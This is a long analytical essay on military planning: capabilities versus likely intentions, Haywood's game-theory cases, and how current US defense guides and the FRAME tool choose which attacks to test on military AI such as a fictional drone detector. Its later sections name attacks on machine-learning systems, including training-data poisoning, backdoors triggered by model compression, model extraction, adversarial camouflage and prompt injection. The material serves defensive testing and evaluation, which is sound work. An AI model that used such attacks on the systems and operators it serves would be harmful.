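Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, complained that planners were neglecting the wars the country was fighting. In a remark quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he compared officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to a homeowner who buys flood insurance for a burning hilltop house instead of putting out the fire.

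Officials must equip troops for the war they are in, whatever method of long-term planning they use, but they sometimes have to pay to prepare for other dangers too. Between 1979 and 1981, while the main danger was a Soviet attack in Europe, successive defense secretaries paid for a force that could deploy rapidly to the Persian Gulf. Davis recalls the objection that moving two or three divisions away from Europe would lose the war there, a result that computer models could produce. Pentagon officials replied that NATO had the equivalent of about 40 divisions while the Gulf had almost nothing. They bought transport, set up a headquarters and improved the airfields on Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean. Davis traces the capabilities that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War directly to those decisions. The officials were still planning for a specific region, though, rather than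 for unspecified threats.

A different weakness in Davis's book gives Peters more support, because it shows that a long and varied list of scenarios can still omit the war that planners end up facing. Davis's 15 scenarios include invading a rogue state to change its regime and attacking terrorists in Afghanistan, but not the years of occupation and insurgency that followed both kinds of operation. None of his seven missions clearly covers those years either.

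*Citing Russia, JFCOM Chief Warns of Hybrid and Irregular Threats* (Castelli, 2009) reports a speech in which General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, said that the Pentagon had become less able to explain to the public why it needed its forces. The argument is that people will pay to defend themselves against an enemy they can picture, but not for a "capability".

The Army's experience in the 1980s partly supports Mattis's view. The Army won over Congress and the public with its AirLand Battle doctrine, a plan for fighting the Soviet army in central Europe. But Mattis was talking about how to win support for a force, and a scenario that is useful for explaining a force may be a poor guide to designing one. Officials can describe a Chinese attack on Taiwan to Congress without making it the only war they buy equipment for.

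Mattis objected to a purely capabilities-based approach, but he was not asking for a return to point scenarios. In the same speech he predicted "hybrid" wars that would mix regular armies, irregular fighters and cyberattacks. He wanted forces that could switch from one kind of fighting to another, which is close to what Davis wanted.

### Studying a real enemy

Colonel Michael Pietrucha made the most serious objection to capabilities-based planning in a 2015 essay for USNI News. He argued that planners who prepare for a collection of enemy weapons excuse themselves from studying any actual enemy's geography, alliances, aims and habits of fighting, and end up planning for a battle on a "flat, featureless Earth".

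His example is a short-range stealth fighter. It would have been a very good idea in Europe in 1990, when there were plenty of hardened airfields and capable allies. Against China, he argues, the only practical base for short-range fighters is Okinawa, which Chinese missiles could devastate. An aircraft for the Pacific needs range and payload much more than stealth, so a bomber would be more useful. A planner who considered only a generic enemy with advanced air defenses might buy the fighter and discover the basing problem later.

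Pietrucha is right about the danger, and the 2001 Review made it more likely by putting an enemy's capabilities ahead of its identity. His example is a weaker objection to Davis, who includes a Chinese attack on Taiwan in his list of scenarios and wants planners to vary conditions such as terrain, bases and enemy strategy. Planners who follow Davis's third step will find that the fighter does well in Europe and badly in the Pacific. But that step requires people who know where the Pacific airfields are and what China has aimed at them. The method therefore needs specific knowledge of adversaries, and a planning office that treats it as a substitute for that knowledge will get poor results.

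Two of Pietrucha's other arguments are weaker. He praises AirLand Battle as the product of close attention to one enemy, but the force it produced fought Iraq in the desert, which suggests that its capabilities were also useful in a war its designers had not planned for. He also lists adversaries that the new approach failed to deter, from al-Qaeda to Russia in Ukraine. But Russia acted in Ukraine several years after Gates had returned to country-specific scenarios, and the list doesn't show that these adversaries would have behaved differently if the Pentagon had named them.

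### A usable rule

These objections still leave a way to choose cases. Planners should begin with specific adversaries, add some generic ones, and look for the tasks that recur across them. For each task, they should vary the conditions that could change the result. They then need to choose a small set of cases, because nobody can examine them all.

RAND's *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense* recommends a "spanning set" of test cases, which stresses an option in every critical dimension. An option that does well in all the cases will probably do well in a real crisis that matches none of them. For the invading army, a spanning set would need at least one fast attack, one large army and one strong air defense. Three versions of the same slow invasion would not be enough, even if intelligence analysts thought a slow invasion was most likely.

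Under this rule, a planner may not drop a case merely because no adversary seems to want it. The planner may still give a probable war more weight when money is short, but should say so and check whether the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. If it does, the choice depends on how much the planner trusts the estimate of what the adversary will do.

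## Should a commander plan for what the enemy can do or for what it will probably do?

American officers were arguing about how far to trust estimates of an enemy's plans long before 2001. The decision they were debating was narrower than the Pentagon's choice of forces, because a commander in the field already has an enemy, a mission and a fixed number of troops, and must choose one plan. He can choose the plan that holds up best against everything the enemy is able to do, or the one that works best against what he expects the enemy to do.

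### The doctrine of capabilities

US military schools taught officers to plan against what the enemy was able to do. Officers worked through a standard form called the Estimate of the Situation. The Naval War College had issued guides to the form since 1910 and included their main features in *Sound Military Decision* (1936).

According to Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, the Army began to emphasize capabilities after World War I. Until then, an intelligence officer had estimated the enemy's mission and deduced from it what the enemy might do. Critics thought this required too much clairvoyance and almost amounted to guessing the worst and staking everything on the guess. Just before World War II, an instructor at the Command and General Staff School liked to settle the argument by citing the German general Alexander von Kluck. In one day during World War I, Kluck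 had changed his mind four times and issued three different orders, so an officer who correctly judged his intentions in the morning could have been wrong by the afternoon.

Under the doctrine that replaced the old method, the intelligence officer had to tell the commander what the enemy could do, and the commander had to weigh each of his own possible plans against each of those capabilities before deciding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined enemy capabilities as the courses of action that the enemy could physically take and that would affect the commander's mission. Officers had to take account of time, distance, weather, terrain and the enemy's strength, so a division three days' march away did not have the capability to attack the next day.

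Under the Army's field manual, intelligence officers were also supposed to say which capabilities the enemy was more likely to use, whenever they had evidence. Kehm complained that officers too often forgot this. Many had come to regard any analysis of intentions as mind-reading.

### Haywood's comparison with game theory

Colonel Oliver Haywood, a student at the Air War College, expressed the doctrine mathematically using game theory, which John von Neumann had developed to analyze contests where each side controls only part of what decides the result. *Military Decision and the Mathematical Theory of Games* (Haywood, 1950) lists the commander's courses of action as the rows of a table and the enemy's as the columns. Each cell gives the result the commander expects from that pair of courses. Haywood's example has three courses on each side.

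| | Enemy course 1 | Enemy course 2 | Enemy course 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own course 1 | Failure | Excellent | Excellent | Failure |
| Own course 2 | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Own course 3 | Excellent | Defeat | Superior | Defeat |

"Failure" means that the commander does not accomplish his mission but keeps his force intact, and "defeat" means that he loses both. Haywood thought that an officer following the doctrine would obviously pick course 2, which cannot turn out worse than fair. Game theorists reach the same answer by the maximin rule, under which a player chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the value of own course *i* against enemy course *j*, the player picks the *i* that gives

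max over *i* of (min over *j* of *a*ᵢⱼ).

A commander who plans for what the enemy can do acts as though the enemy will discover his plan and then choose the best reply to it, so Haywood called this the most conservative way to play. He thought it suited a country that could win through superior strength, and he doubted that the United States could still count on having that advantage. He also noticed that bolder American commanders had departed from the rule by relying partly on what they thought the enemy intended.

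A commander can sometimes improve on maximin without guessing at intentions, by leaving his choice partly to chance. Haywood showed this with a table of numbers:

| | Enemy course 1 | Enemy course 2 | Enemy course 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own course 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Own course 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own course 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

Maximin again selects course 2, which guarantees 0.5. Suppose instead that the commander draws lots, with a one-fifth chance of course 1 and a four-fifths chance of course 2. Against enemy course 1 he can expect

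(1/5 × 0) + (4/5 × 0.75) = 0.6,

and against either of the others

(1/5 × 1.0) + (4/5 × 0.5) = 0.6.

The commander averages 0.6 whatever the enemy does. An enemy who knows the odds cannot exploit them, because he doesn't know how the draw will come out. In any single battle, though, the commander may get 0.

Haywood's equation of the doctrine with maximin is open to question. Under the wording he was interpreting, a commander was to choose the course with the "greatest promise of success" in view of the enemy's capabilities, and maximin is only one exact way to weigh promise. Kehm thought the commander was supposed to find the most effective way of accomplishing the mission in the face of all the enemy's capabilities, which might not be the most certain way, since the most certain way might also be the bloodiest. On that reading, an officer with Haywood's first table could defend course 1,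 provided he could accept a failure that left his force intact. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, found that the steps of the estimate had hardly changed since 1950 and that Army doctrine still contained no defined method for selecting a course of action.

Kehm also rejected a Colonel Kirtland's objection that only the stronger side could safely plan on capabilities alone. Kehm answered that this was like saying a man in debt cannot use arithmetic, because a weak commander can still work out which plan will hurt him least. That is true, but it does not resolve Haywood's worry. If every plan's worst outcome is defeat, maximin gives the weaker side no reason to prefer one plan to another, and that side may have to gamble on what the enemy will do.

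### The Bismarck Sea

*Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) tests the comparison on two battles of World War II. In early 1943, the Japanese were about to send a troop convoy from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, had orders to destroy it. The convoy could sail north or south of New Britain, a three-day voyage either way, and Kenney had to decide where to concentrate his search.

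*Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) explains where the numbers come from. Cloud would hide a convoy on the northern route for the first day, while the southern route would be clear throughout. If Kenney's aircraft were on the wrong side, they would lose a day moving across. Koudela's Hungarian study of Haywood's work, *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak*, reproduces Haywood's table of the days left for bombing.

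| | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Kenney searches north | 2 days | 2 days |
| Kenney searches south | 1 day | 3 days |

Searching north guarantees two days and searching south guarantees only one, so maximin favors the north. A commander who relied on intentions would need an estimate of where the convoy was going. If *p* is the chance that it takes the southern route, searching south gives an expected

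3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* days.

That is more than two days only when *p* is above one half. At 80 percent it is 2.6 days, so an officer who trusted that estimate would search south for an average gain of 0.6 days. He would also accept a one-in-five chance of getting one day of bombing when he could have had two.

But Kenney had little reason to believe in a figure like 80 percent. On the northern route, the Japanese would face two days of bombing if he searched north and one if he searched south, compared with two or three on the southern route. The northern route was never worse for them and might be better. An American officer who put himself in the Japanese commander's place would therefore expect the convoy in the north and search there, for the same reason as an officer who considered only capabilities. Koudela points out that learning the enemy's decision makes no difference in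 such a situation unless the enemy is about to do something foolish.

Bainbridge treats Kenney's choice as a tie until he considers the Japanese side, because the days in each row add up to four. Adding them up assumes the two routes are equally likely, and at *p* = ½ the expected values are equal. The two choices have different worst cases, however, so a commander who doesn't know the route still has a reason to search north if he wants to limit his losses.

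Both sides went north. Allied aircraft sank all the troop transports and half of the escort ships. The scale of the disaster does not show that the Japanese chose the wrong route. Koudela notes that a similar convoy had got through two months earlier, and the Japanese did not know that the Americans had a new bombing technique. More damage per day would have made every cell in the table worse for them without changing which route was better. Expecting that damage might have persuaded them not to sail, but the table does not include that option. Planning from such a table protects a commander only against the possibilities that someone thought to include.

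### Avranches

In Haywood's other case, the two ways of planning lead to different decisions. In the summer of 1944, American troops broke out of Normandy through a narrow gap near the town of Avranches, between the German forces and the sea. Some raced west into Brittany, as Schellenberg recounts in *Pure Conflict*, while others began to advance east. The German commander, Günther von Kluge, could attack the gap to try to cut off the Americans who had passed through it, or withdraw. General Omar Bradley could use his available troops to reinforce the gap, send them east against the German retreat, or hold them where they were for a day. Koudela gives the result Haywood expected from each of the six combinations of choices.

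| | Germans attack the gap | Germans withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the gap | Gap stays open | Weak pressure on the retreat |
| Send troops east | Germans close the gap | Strong pressure on the retreat |
| Hold for a day | Gap stays open and Germans are surrounded | Moderate pressure on the retreat |

Holding is better for Bradley than reinforcing whatever the Germans do, so he can rule out reinforcing. Holding is also his maximin choice, because it guarantees him at least moderate pressure on the retreat. Von Kluge's safest course is to withdraw. If Bradley is confident that von Kluge will play safe, he should send the troops east for the stronger result. If von Kluge sees that coming, he should attack and close the gap. If Bradley expects an attack, he should hold and surround the attackers, and if von Kluge expects that, he should withdraw after all. Each choice gives the other side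 a reason to change its own, so the cycle repeats without end. In the Bismarck Sea, by contrast, neither side could have gained by changing only its own route.

Haywood ranked the outcomes at Avranches without measuring them, but invented scores show how much an estimate of German intentions would have to bear. Let the six outcomes score from 6, for surrounding the Germans, down to 1, for losing the gap. Holding scores 6 against an attack and 4 against a withdrawal, while going east scores 1 and 5. If *r* is the chance of an attack, going east is better when

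5 − 4*r* > 4 + 2*r*,

or when *r* is less than one sixth. Bradley would need to be more than 83 percent sure of a withdrawal. If losing the gap were a catastrophe that scored −10, he would need to be more than 94 percent sure. The worse the possible loss, the better his knowledge of the enemy has to be before he can safely act on it.

Bradley could also choose at random. With the original scores, a one-third chance of going east and a two-thirds chance of holding would average about 4.3 against either German move, slightly more than the 4 that holding guarantees. Few generals would want to justify losing an army because of a random choice. Haywood admitted that such mixed strategies raised difficulties and thought they might be most useful to small units. That makes sense because a patrol leader who varies his route every night can expect his results to come close to the average over time,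 whereas Bradley faced this decision once.

The invented scores also illustrate why game theory has not become routine for staff officers. To use it, somebody has to turn a battle into numbers. Cantwell proposed a ten-step procedure for this, but Lunde (2020), in *The Use of Game Theory at the Operational Level*, found that military practitioners still tended not to use game theory to plan campaigns. Critics said it took too long to teach and that real operations were too complicated to reduce to a simple game.

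Koudela writes that both generals decided rationally, but that Hitler overruled von Kluge and ordered him to attack. The attack ended in catastrophic losses, and von Kluge killed himself. This is a strong case for the doctrine of capabilities, because an American intelligence officer could have judged von Kluge's wishes perfectly and still have predicted the wrong move.

### Codebreaking and the two battles

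The history behind these cases is less reliable than the arithmetic. The Israeli analyst Itzhak Ravid wrote in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* (1990), published in the same journal as Haywood's 1954 paper, that facts revealed long afterward had changed the understanding of the historical case and were relevant to the core of Haywood's paper. Koudela cites Ravid as showing that Haywood got details of the commanders' decisions wrong, but does not think this makes the paper less important.

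Codebreaking is probably part of the explanation, since the Allies' success in reading German radio messages was still secret in 1954. This is an inference, but the Normandy campaign offers some support. Military History Now's *Ultra and Overlord* (2019) reports that on August 17, 1944, Ultra, the Allied codebreaking operation, intercepted six of the ten parts of a German order to withdraw from Normandy. That was ten days after the fighting at Avranches, so it does not establish what Bradley knew when he had to choose. An intelligence officer in his army group wrote that 70 percent of the best information came from sources such as aerial scouts, the French Resistance and prisoners.

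If Bradley did have warning of the German attack, his decision is not an example of a commander preparing for everything the enemy could do, because he had good evidence of what it was about to do. Kenney's case is less affected. According to Bainbridge, radio intercepts gave the Americans the convoy's origin, destination and date but not its route, which is the one thing the table assumes Kenney did not know. The maximin calculations do not depend on what either general knew. The history matters instead to the claim that successful commanders decided this way, and two battles chosen by the theory's author would be weak evidence for that even if every detail were right.

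### The trouble with listing capabilities

A commander who plans against everything the enemy can do needs a list of the possibilities. In a 1956 essay for the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, Abbot Smith, a historian with long experience in intelligence, described how hard such a list is to write. The agency had borrowed the idea of capabilities from the armed forces, and Smith approved. He wrote that predicting what a country will do takes "divination, and luck", while analysts can be trained to set out what it can do.

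They first have to decide how much opposition to assume. One of Smith's sample statements was that the Chinese Communists could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina. It did not address whether the United States could stop them. Smith called this a gross capability and contrasted it with a net capability, which allows for resistance. His example of a net capability was that China could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces defended it. Policymakers needed net estimates, but CIA analysts did not know US war plans, and the military had warned them not to assess their own side. As a result, no national estimate gave the likely outcome of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

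Kehm, replying to Smith, disliked the terms. He argued that the Soviets could do almost anything if unopposed, so a list of gross capabilities would never end. A capability exists only under stated conditions and changes with them. Between September 1943 and June 1944, the Germans could do steadily less against a landing in Normandy as the Allies gained equipment and Italy left the war.

Even a list of what a country could do under stated conditions will be too long to use, so Smith thought analysts had to shorten it by judging what the country was likely to do. They could drop an action that served none of the country's aims, that its politics or morals ruled out, or that would lose it more than it gained. Britain could have conquered Iceland in 1956, and that would have affected American security, but no analyst needed to list it. The stricter military teachers allowed no such cuts. Some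 even held that a commander must prepare for every enemy capability as if the enemy were certain to use it. Smith found this "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever done it.

He knew the danger of ruling out too many actions. Few analysts would have predicted that Tito would break with Stalin, or that the United States would give up isolationism. He advised treating everything a nation could physically do as a capability, "rejecting many as improbable but none as impossible". He also kept improbable actions in consideration if their consequences would be enormous. A deliberate Soviet war against the United States seemed highly improbable, yet no estimate on the Soviet Union would have left it out.

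Smith's essay shows that nobody can draw up a usable list of capabilities without some view of intent. The two kinds of planning can still differ, because some judgments about intent are much easier than others. An analyst needs very little insight to rule out a British invasion of Iceland, but a great deal to say whether a convoy is 40 or 60 percent likely to take the southern route. A planner can use the easy judgments without basing a battle plan on the hard ones.

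### The most likely and the most dangerous course

Some officers simplified the doctrine by preparing for the worst thing the enemy could do. Kehm quoted one, later a general, who taught his subordinates to choose the plan with the best chance against the enemy's "most dangerous capability". Kehm considered this a return to guessing at intentions, because the officer was assuming that the enemy would use that one capability. Preparing for the worst also differs from maximin. In Haywood's first table, the most dangerous enemy course is course 2, the only one that can inflict a defeat. Own course 1 is the best reply to it and gives an excellent result, but fails if the enemy picks course 1. Maximin selects own course 2, which is safe against all three enemy courses, though it is not the best reply to any of them.

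Kehm wanted to keep the focus on capabilities and add a short paragraph on the enemy's intentions to both the intelligence officer's estimate and the commander's. The writer would either give the evidence that the enemy intended to use a particular capability or say that no reliable evidence existed. Kehm insisted on evidence partly because an enemy can plant false signs of its intentions.

US planning staffs now routinely give the commander both kinds of judgment by describing at least two enemy courses of action, the one they consider most likely and the one they consider most dangerous. The commander typically builds the main plan around the likely course, then makes sure the force could survive the dangerous one, perhaps by keeping troops in reserve or preparing an alternative plan. This limits the damage if the estimate of intentions is wrong, without requiring the commander to treat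 every remote possibility as a certainty.

The enemy's most dangerous course depends on the commander's own plan, so the staff has to reassess it for each plan the commander is considering. At Avranches, a German attack was the greater danger if Bradley sent his troops east. If he held them in place, an attack would have suited him very well, and a German withdrawal was the worse result.

Describing only two enemy courses may also leave out one that matters. Suppose the staff tells the commander in Haywood's first table only that enemy course 3 is the most likely and enemy course 2 the most dangerous. His own course 1 gives an excellent result against both, so he would naturally choose it. But it fails against enemy course 1, which the staff left out because it was neither the most likely nor the most dangerous. With only three enemy courses, the staff could have described them all. Smith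 would have let analysts present up to half a dozen alternatives, and Davis later wanted planners to vary the conditions of each mission for a similar reason.

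## Which rule do today's guides for testing military AI follow?

The main rule now in force combines threat-based and capabilities-based planning. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103 Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in effect since February 25, requires a test to account for an adversary's "most likely and most dangerous courses of action", the same two judgments that planning staffs give a commander. The most likely course depends partly on what the adversary intends, while the most dangerous depends on what it can do and how much harm would follow.

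Today's guides for testing military AI follow different rules. In a capabilities-based guide, testers choose attacks by what an adversary could do and the damage that would result, while in a likelihood-based guide they choose by how probable an attack is. Some guides only list attacks or protections and let whoever runs the program choose which attacks to test.

### The 2026 cyber testing manual

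Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building or changing a system, so that they can fix the problems testers find. The manual applies to cyber tests of every system in the Department of Defense, from early research to old equipment that is getting new software. Operational testers, who test a system under realistic field conditions, have a separate manual for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

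A cyber working group plans the tests. It includes engineers, testers, intelligence specialists and people who will operate the system. The Department of Defense's cyber testing page lists six activities that the group repeats as the system changes. The group reviews the security requirements, studies current threat assessments, maps the attack surface (all the points where an attacker could reach the system), identifies the functions that the mission depends on, and collects earlier test results. It uses all of this in the sixth activity, a mission-based cyber risk assessment.

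To test the fictional drone detector, the group would first ask intelligence analysts who might attack it and how. The group's map of the attack surface would include the contractor's network, the downloaded model, the labeled frames and the channel that delivers updates to the drone. For AI components, the Department of War tells groups to consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, "altered analytics", and model extraction. The group would then decide which functions matter most. Missing a tank, for example, might do more harm to the mission than calling a van a car.

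The risk assessment includes a war game. People playing the attacker work through possible attacks with defenders, operators and design engineers, and the group judges what each attack would do to the mission. The result is a ranked list of potential vulnerabilities, with recommendations for testing.

The instructions for this ranking combine both rules. The department wants groups to set testing priorities "based on projected impacts from cyber effects", a standard that concerns only harm. But the required inputs include intelligence on the adversary's "means or capability, opportunity or tactics, and motive or intent". The manual has no formula or weights for combining the two rules, so two groups with the same evidence could reasonably produce different lists if one gave most weight to harm and the other to motive.

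The advice on particular kinds of test also mixes the two rules. For supply chains, testers should focus on parts and suppliers that could have the "greatest impact on the system's mission and provide easy adversarial access". That is a capabilities-based standard, because it depends on harm and access and not on whether anyone wants to attack the supplier. For threat hunting, in which testers search for malicious code that may already be in the system, the department advises them to "simulate the most likely threat steps".

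Test plans must also include all relevant methods "used by threat actors", as identified from public, commercial and intelligence sources. A strict reading excludes attacks that have worked only in a laboratory. For example, a backdoor that activates when engineers compress the model would not qualify until a threat actor used one. The duty to consider the most dangerous course of action or the list of AI attacks could bring such attacks back in, but a program manager short of money could argue that neither requires a test.

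Several other provisions push testers beyond their original list. The risk assessment has to "inform, and not limit" later tests. Each plan has to define how freely the test team may move through the system, adapt to what it finds and look for new vulnerabilities. The team is not allowed to skip a component just because it knows the component will fail. These provisions reduce the danger of preparing for only two enemy courses of action and overlooking a third, but they do not add days to the test schedule.

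Covering a truck with patterned netting is an important attack on the drone detector, but it fits poorly into this process. The manual is about attacks in cyberspace, and the netting is hard to describe as one. The AI entry on the department's checklist also mentions "other attacks", which might cover it. But a program office that read the manual narrowly could complete its cyber tests without flying the drone over a camouflaged truck. The people who test the detector's ordinary accuracy would then have to think of doing so.

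### Turning intelligence into ratings

The working group gets some of its information about adversaries from a validated online life cycle threat report, which intelligence analysts prepare for an acquisition program. The Department of War requires groups to use this report "as available", so a small program may have to work without one. A report about the threats to one system is a natural basis for threat-based planning, but a group can also use it to learn what adversaries can do.

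In *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (2025), Sarah Standard, a deputy director in the Pentagon's developmental testing office, demonstrated one way to turn such intelligence into numbers. The example is an invented emergency dispatch system with a cloud service, a gateway in each vehicle and a user terminal. Air Force testers gave each of four entry points two scores from 1 to 5.

| Entry point | Technical rating | Threat rating |
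|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's internal network, through the gateway's Ethernet port | 4 | 5 |
| USB ports on the terminal | 1 | 4 |
| Company that supplies the gateway | 5 | 5 |
| Company that supplies the terminal | 5 | 5 |

The technical rating measures how feasible an attack is on this system. The vehicle's network accepts any properly formed message without checking who sent it, so it would be easy to exploit. The testers took off one point because an attacker would first need physical access or sophisticated remote access. An adversary's skill alone does not make an attack feasible. The imagined adversary is good at attacks through removable media, but the dispatch system's owners have disabled the USB ports and destroyed them with epoxy.

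The threat rating mostly measures an adversary's skill, so the 5 for the vehicle network is not a prediction that someone would attack it. The testers mention the adversary's motivation only for the two suppliers. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* has separate five-level scales for an adversary's capability, its intent and how closely it targets a particular organization. The phrases that justify a 5 and a 4 in the dispatch example, "very sophisticated level of expertise" and "sophisticated level of expertise", match the top two levels of the capability scale.

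The standard's example has no formula for combining the two scores, and the obvious ones work badly. The testers call the USB port attack impossible, but its average score is 2.5, half the maximum. Multiplying the scores gives 4 out of 25, which is better but still not zero. A team would do better to remove infeasible attacks first and then rank the rest.

Intent appears elsewhere in the example. The invented intelligence includes a finding that adversaries are "highly interested in compromising cloud-based architectures", and an attack on the cloud service is first on the initial list of things to test. The example therefore combines the two rules, as does the manual that followed it seven months later.

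Standard also lists priorities that do not depend on choosing an attack. Testers should find out how the system works when part of it is compromised, whether it can switch to a backup, how far the damage spreads and how the system recovers. A team testing the drone detector could similarly put false boxes on the analyst's screen and measure how long she takes to notice. It would not need to decide whether a backdoor, a decoy or a hacker had produced them. This test would be sensible under either planning rule, but it would not show which attacks the detector can resist.

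### Adversary tiers

A test team can also describe its opponent by ability alone. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, did this for ordinary computer systems in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), which sorted adversaries into six tiers. Adversaries in the bottom two tiers exploit known vulnerabilities, those in the middle two can discover new ones, and those in the top two can create vulnerabilities where none existed, for example by tampering with a product before the customer receives it. Those in the highest tier can also combine such operations with spies and military force.

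These tiers are capabilities-based. A team can decide that a system must withstand a fourth-tier adversary, then test the attacks such an adversary could carry out, without asking which country wants to carry them out. In the drone example, a low-tier adversary could use published code to design a camouflage pattern. Planting a backdoor in the pretrained model before the engineers downloaded it would be closer to the fifth tier.

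That mapping is an extrapolation, and its weakness is that the board ranked adversaries by their skill and resources in attacking computers, while some attacks on a detector depend more on being in the right place. A truck crew needs very little computing skill to use printed netting once somebody else has designed the pattern, but a highly skilled hacker on another continent has no truck to put it on. A team that tested only against the highest tier would be treating it as a bounding threat, and could miss the attack that the crew would find easiest.

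### Guidance written for AI

The Department of Defense's most detailed public advice on testing machine learning is its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published a year before the cyber manual. Its central distinction is between average and worst-case performance. The department expects machine-learning systems to need "separate characterization" of the two, because a good average can hide severe failures.

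Testers of physical equipment usually take measurements at well-chosen points and estimate what happens in between. Testing the drone detector this way might show that it finds nine trucks out of ten at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 meters. Testers could often assume that an aircraft engine or a radio would perform similarly at 1,200 meters, but a neural network may fail abruptly there when the sun is low and the road is wet. The guidebook therefore warns that the standard methods tend to make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are.

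The recommended remedy is an adversarial search, in which the result of each test determines the next. A program might change the shade of a simulated truck slightly, keep the change if the detector's confidence fell, and repeat this thousands of times. The available tools for this need a simulated environment that the Department of Defense has approved for that use. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) repeats the underlying concern that AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios".

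Searching for the worst failure is closest to the capabilities-based rule, since testers don't ask whether an enemy plans to cause it. But the worst case depends on the model, and an unlimited search will find failures that no adversary could produce, such as one that requires repainting an entire hillside. The team has to tell the search program how much of the scene may change, which means describing an adversary's capability. The advice becomes a rule for choosing attacks only after someone sets those limits.

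The guidebook considers likelihood again when it discusses robustness. The Department of Defense notes that some of a model's worst behavior will occur in conditions that are "rarely experienced in actual operations and impose tolerable risk". This is reasonable when the conditions arise by chance. If the detector fails only in freezing fog, and the drone seldom flies in it, the Air Force may decide to live with the problem. But an adversary who learns about the weakness will wait for freezing fog. A failure that is rare in peacetime records can become common in war, so a team should not use such records to dismiss a weakness that an enemy could exploit.

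The guidebook leaves the cyber risks of AI to a later document, the third version of the Pentagon's guidebook for cyber testing. That version appeared in June 2025, but according to Standard, its material on AI was to come out separately as an online appendix in August. Officials thus moved the subject twice, and teams that wanted advice on poisoning or model theft had to wait.

The Department of Defense's chief information officer published the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which "heavily relies on ATLAS", MITRE's catalog of attack methods, and also draws on interviews with specialists inside the department. The guide matches threats to the stages of an AI system's life, from design to monitoring, and to security controls from the government's standard list. A team building the drone detector could look up the development stage to find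 its threats and the protections the department suggests.

The guide leaves "stakeholders" to select requirements by deciding whether they are "appropriate and feasible". This is not a capabilities-based rule, because "feasible" here refers to what the system's owner can do to protect it, not what an attacker can do to break it. For example, an owner might decide that encrypting the model on the drone's small computer was not feasible, and that decision would benefit an adversary who recovered a crashed drone. The instruction does not cover how to choose which attacks to test.

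The grades in the ATLAS catalog can help a team check that an attack is possible, but they do not rank attacks for a particular system. If a team following the chief information officer's guide arrives at 20 techniques and can afford to test only six, it still needs another way to choose among them.

In section 1512 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress also ordered a department-wide policy on AI security and listed threats it must address. These include model tampering, model extraction and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Naming an attack makes it harder for officials to ignore, but the list does not rank the threats, so it also gives no guidance on which attack to test first.

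The choice of rule has become more pressing because the department wants to field AI faster. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated slow testing and certification as obstacles to remove. A program that gets three weeks of testing instead of three months will have to leave out more attacks, so any fault in its rule for choosing which to test will matter more.

### FRAME, a tool for ranking attacks

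None of the Pentagon guides discussed so far gives a formula for ranking attacks on a machine-learning system. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel describe a tool they built that does. The software uses a system owner's answers to 33 questions to produce a ranked list of attacks. The owner needs to know the system well but does not have to be an expert on attacking it.

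The owner first chooses one type of attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. The owner then answers 11 questions about how much damage various results would do, from a single wrong answer to a stolen copy of the model. Another 18 questions cover conditions that make attacks easier or harder, such as whether this attacker could change the training data or place an object in front of a sensor. The last four cover the type of model, its task, its data and its field of use. A language model rewrites the questions to suit the system.

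For each attack *a*, the software multiplies the scores of all the conditions that the attack needs, each between 0 and 1:

*F*(*a*) = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ.

An attack that needs many things to go right gets a low feasibility score. The software scores digital attacks, such as sending an altered file, separately from physical ones, such as putting a sticker on a sign. It then takes logarithms of the scores and rescales them so that the easiest attack of each kind gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.

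Next, the software estimates how often the attack succeeds, from a database of published experiments. If no experiment matches the owner's system exactly, it uses less similar ones and gives them less weight. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood, *L*, and combines the digital and physical versions:

*L*(*a*) = 1 − (1 − *L*_digital)(1 − *L*_physical).

The final score runs from 0 to 10:

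*S*(*a*) = 10 × *L*(*a*) × *I*(*a*),

where *I* is the impact. Shapira and colleagues describe the impact as rising with the number and severity of the harms, but the formula they print, the product of (1 − severity) over all the harms, falls as severity rises. Subtracting that product from 1 would give the behavior they describe, and is presumably what they meant.

The rescaling has a large effect on the ranking, as an invented example from the drone detector shows. Suppose an enemy could paint trucks with a pattern designed on a substitute model, and the three conditions for this score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The feasibility is 0.24. The enemy could also stage odd-looking vehicles to poison the next round of training, with conditions that score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, for a feasibility of 0.01. If painting is the easiest physical attack and the hardest has a feasibility of 0.001, the rescaled figures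 are 1 for painting and

(log 0.01 − log 0.001) / (log 0.24 − log 0.001) ≈ 0.42

for poisoning. Painting began 24 times as feasible and ends up less than two and a half times as feasible.

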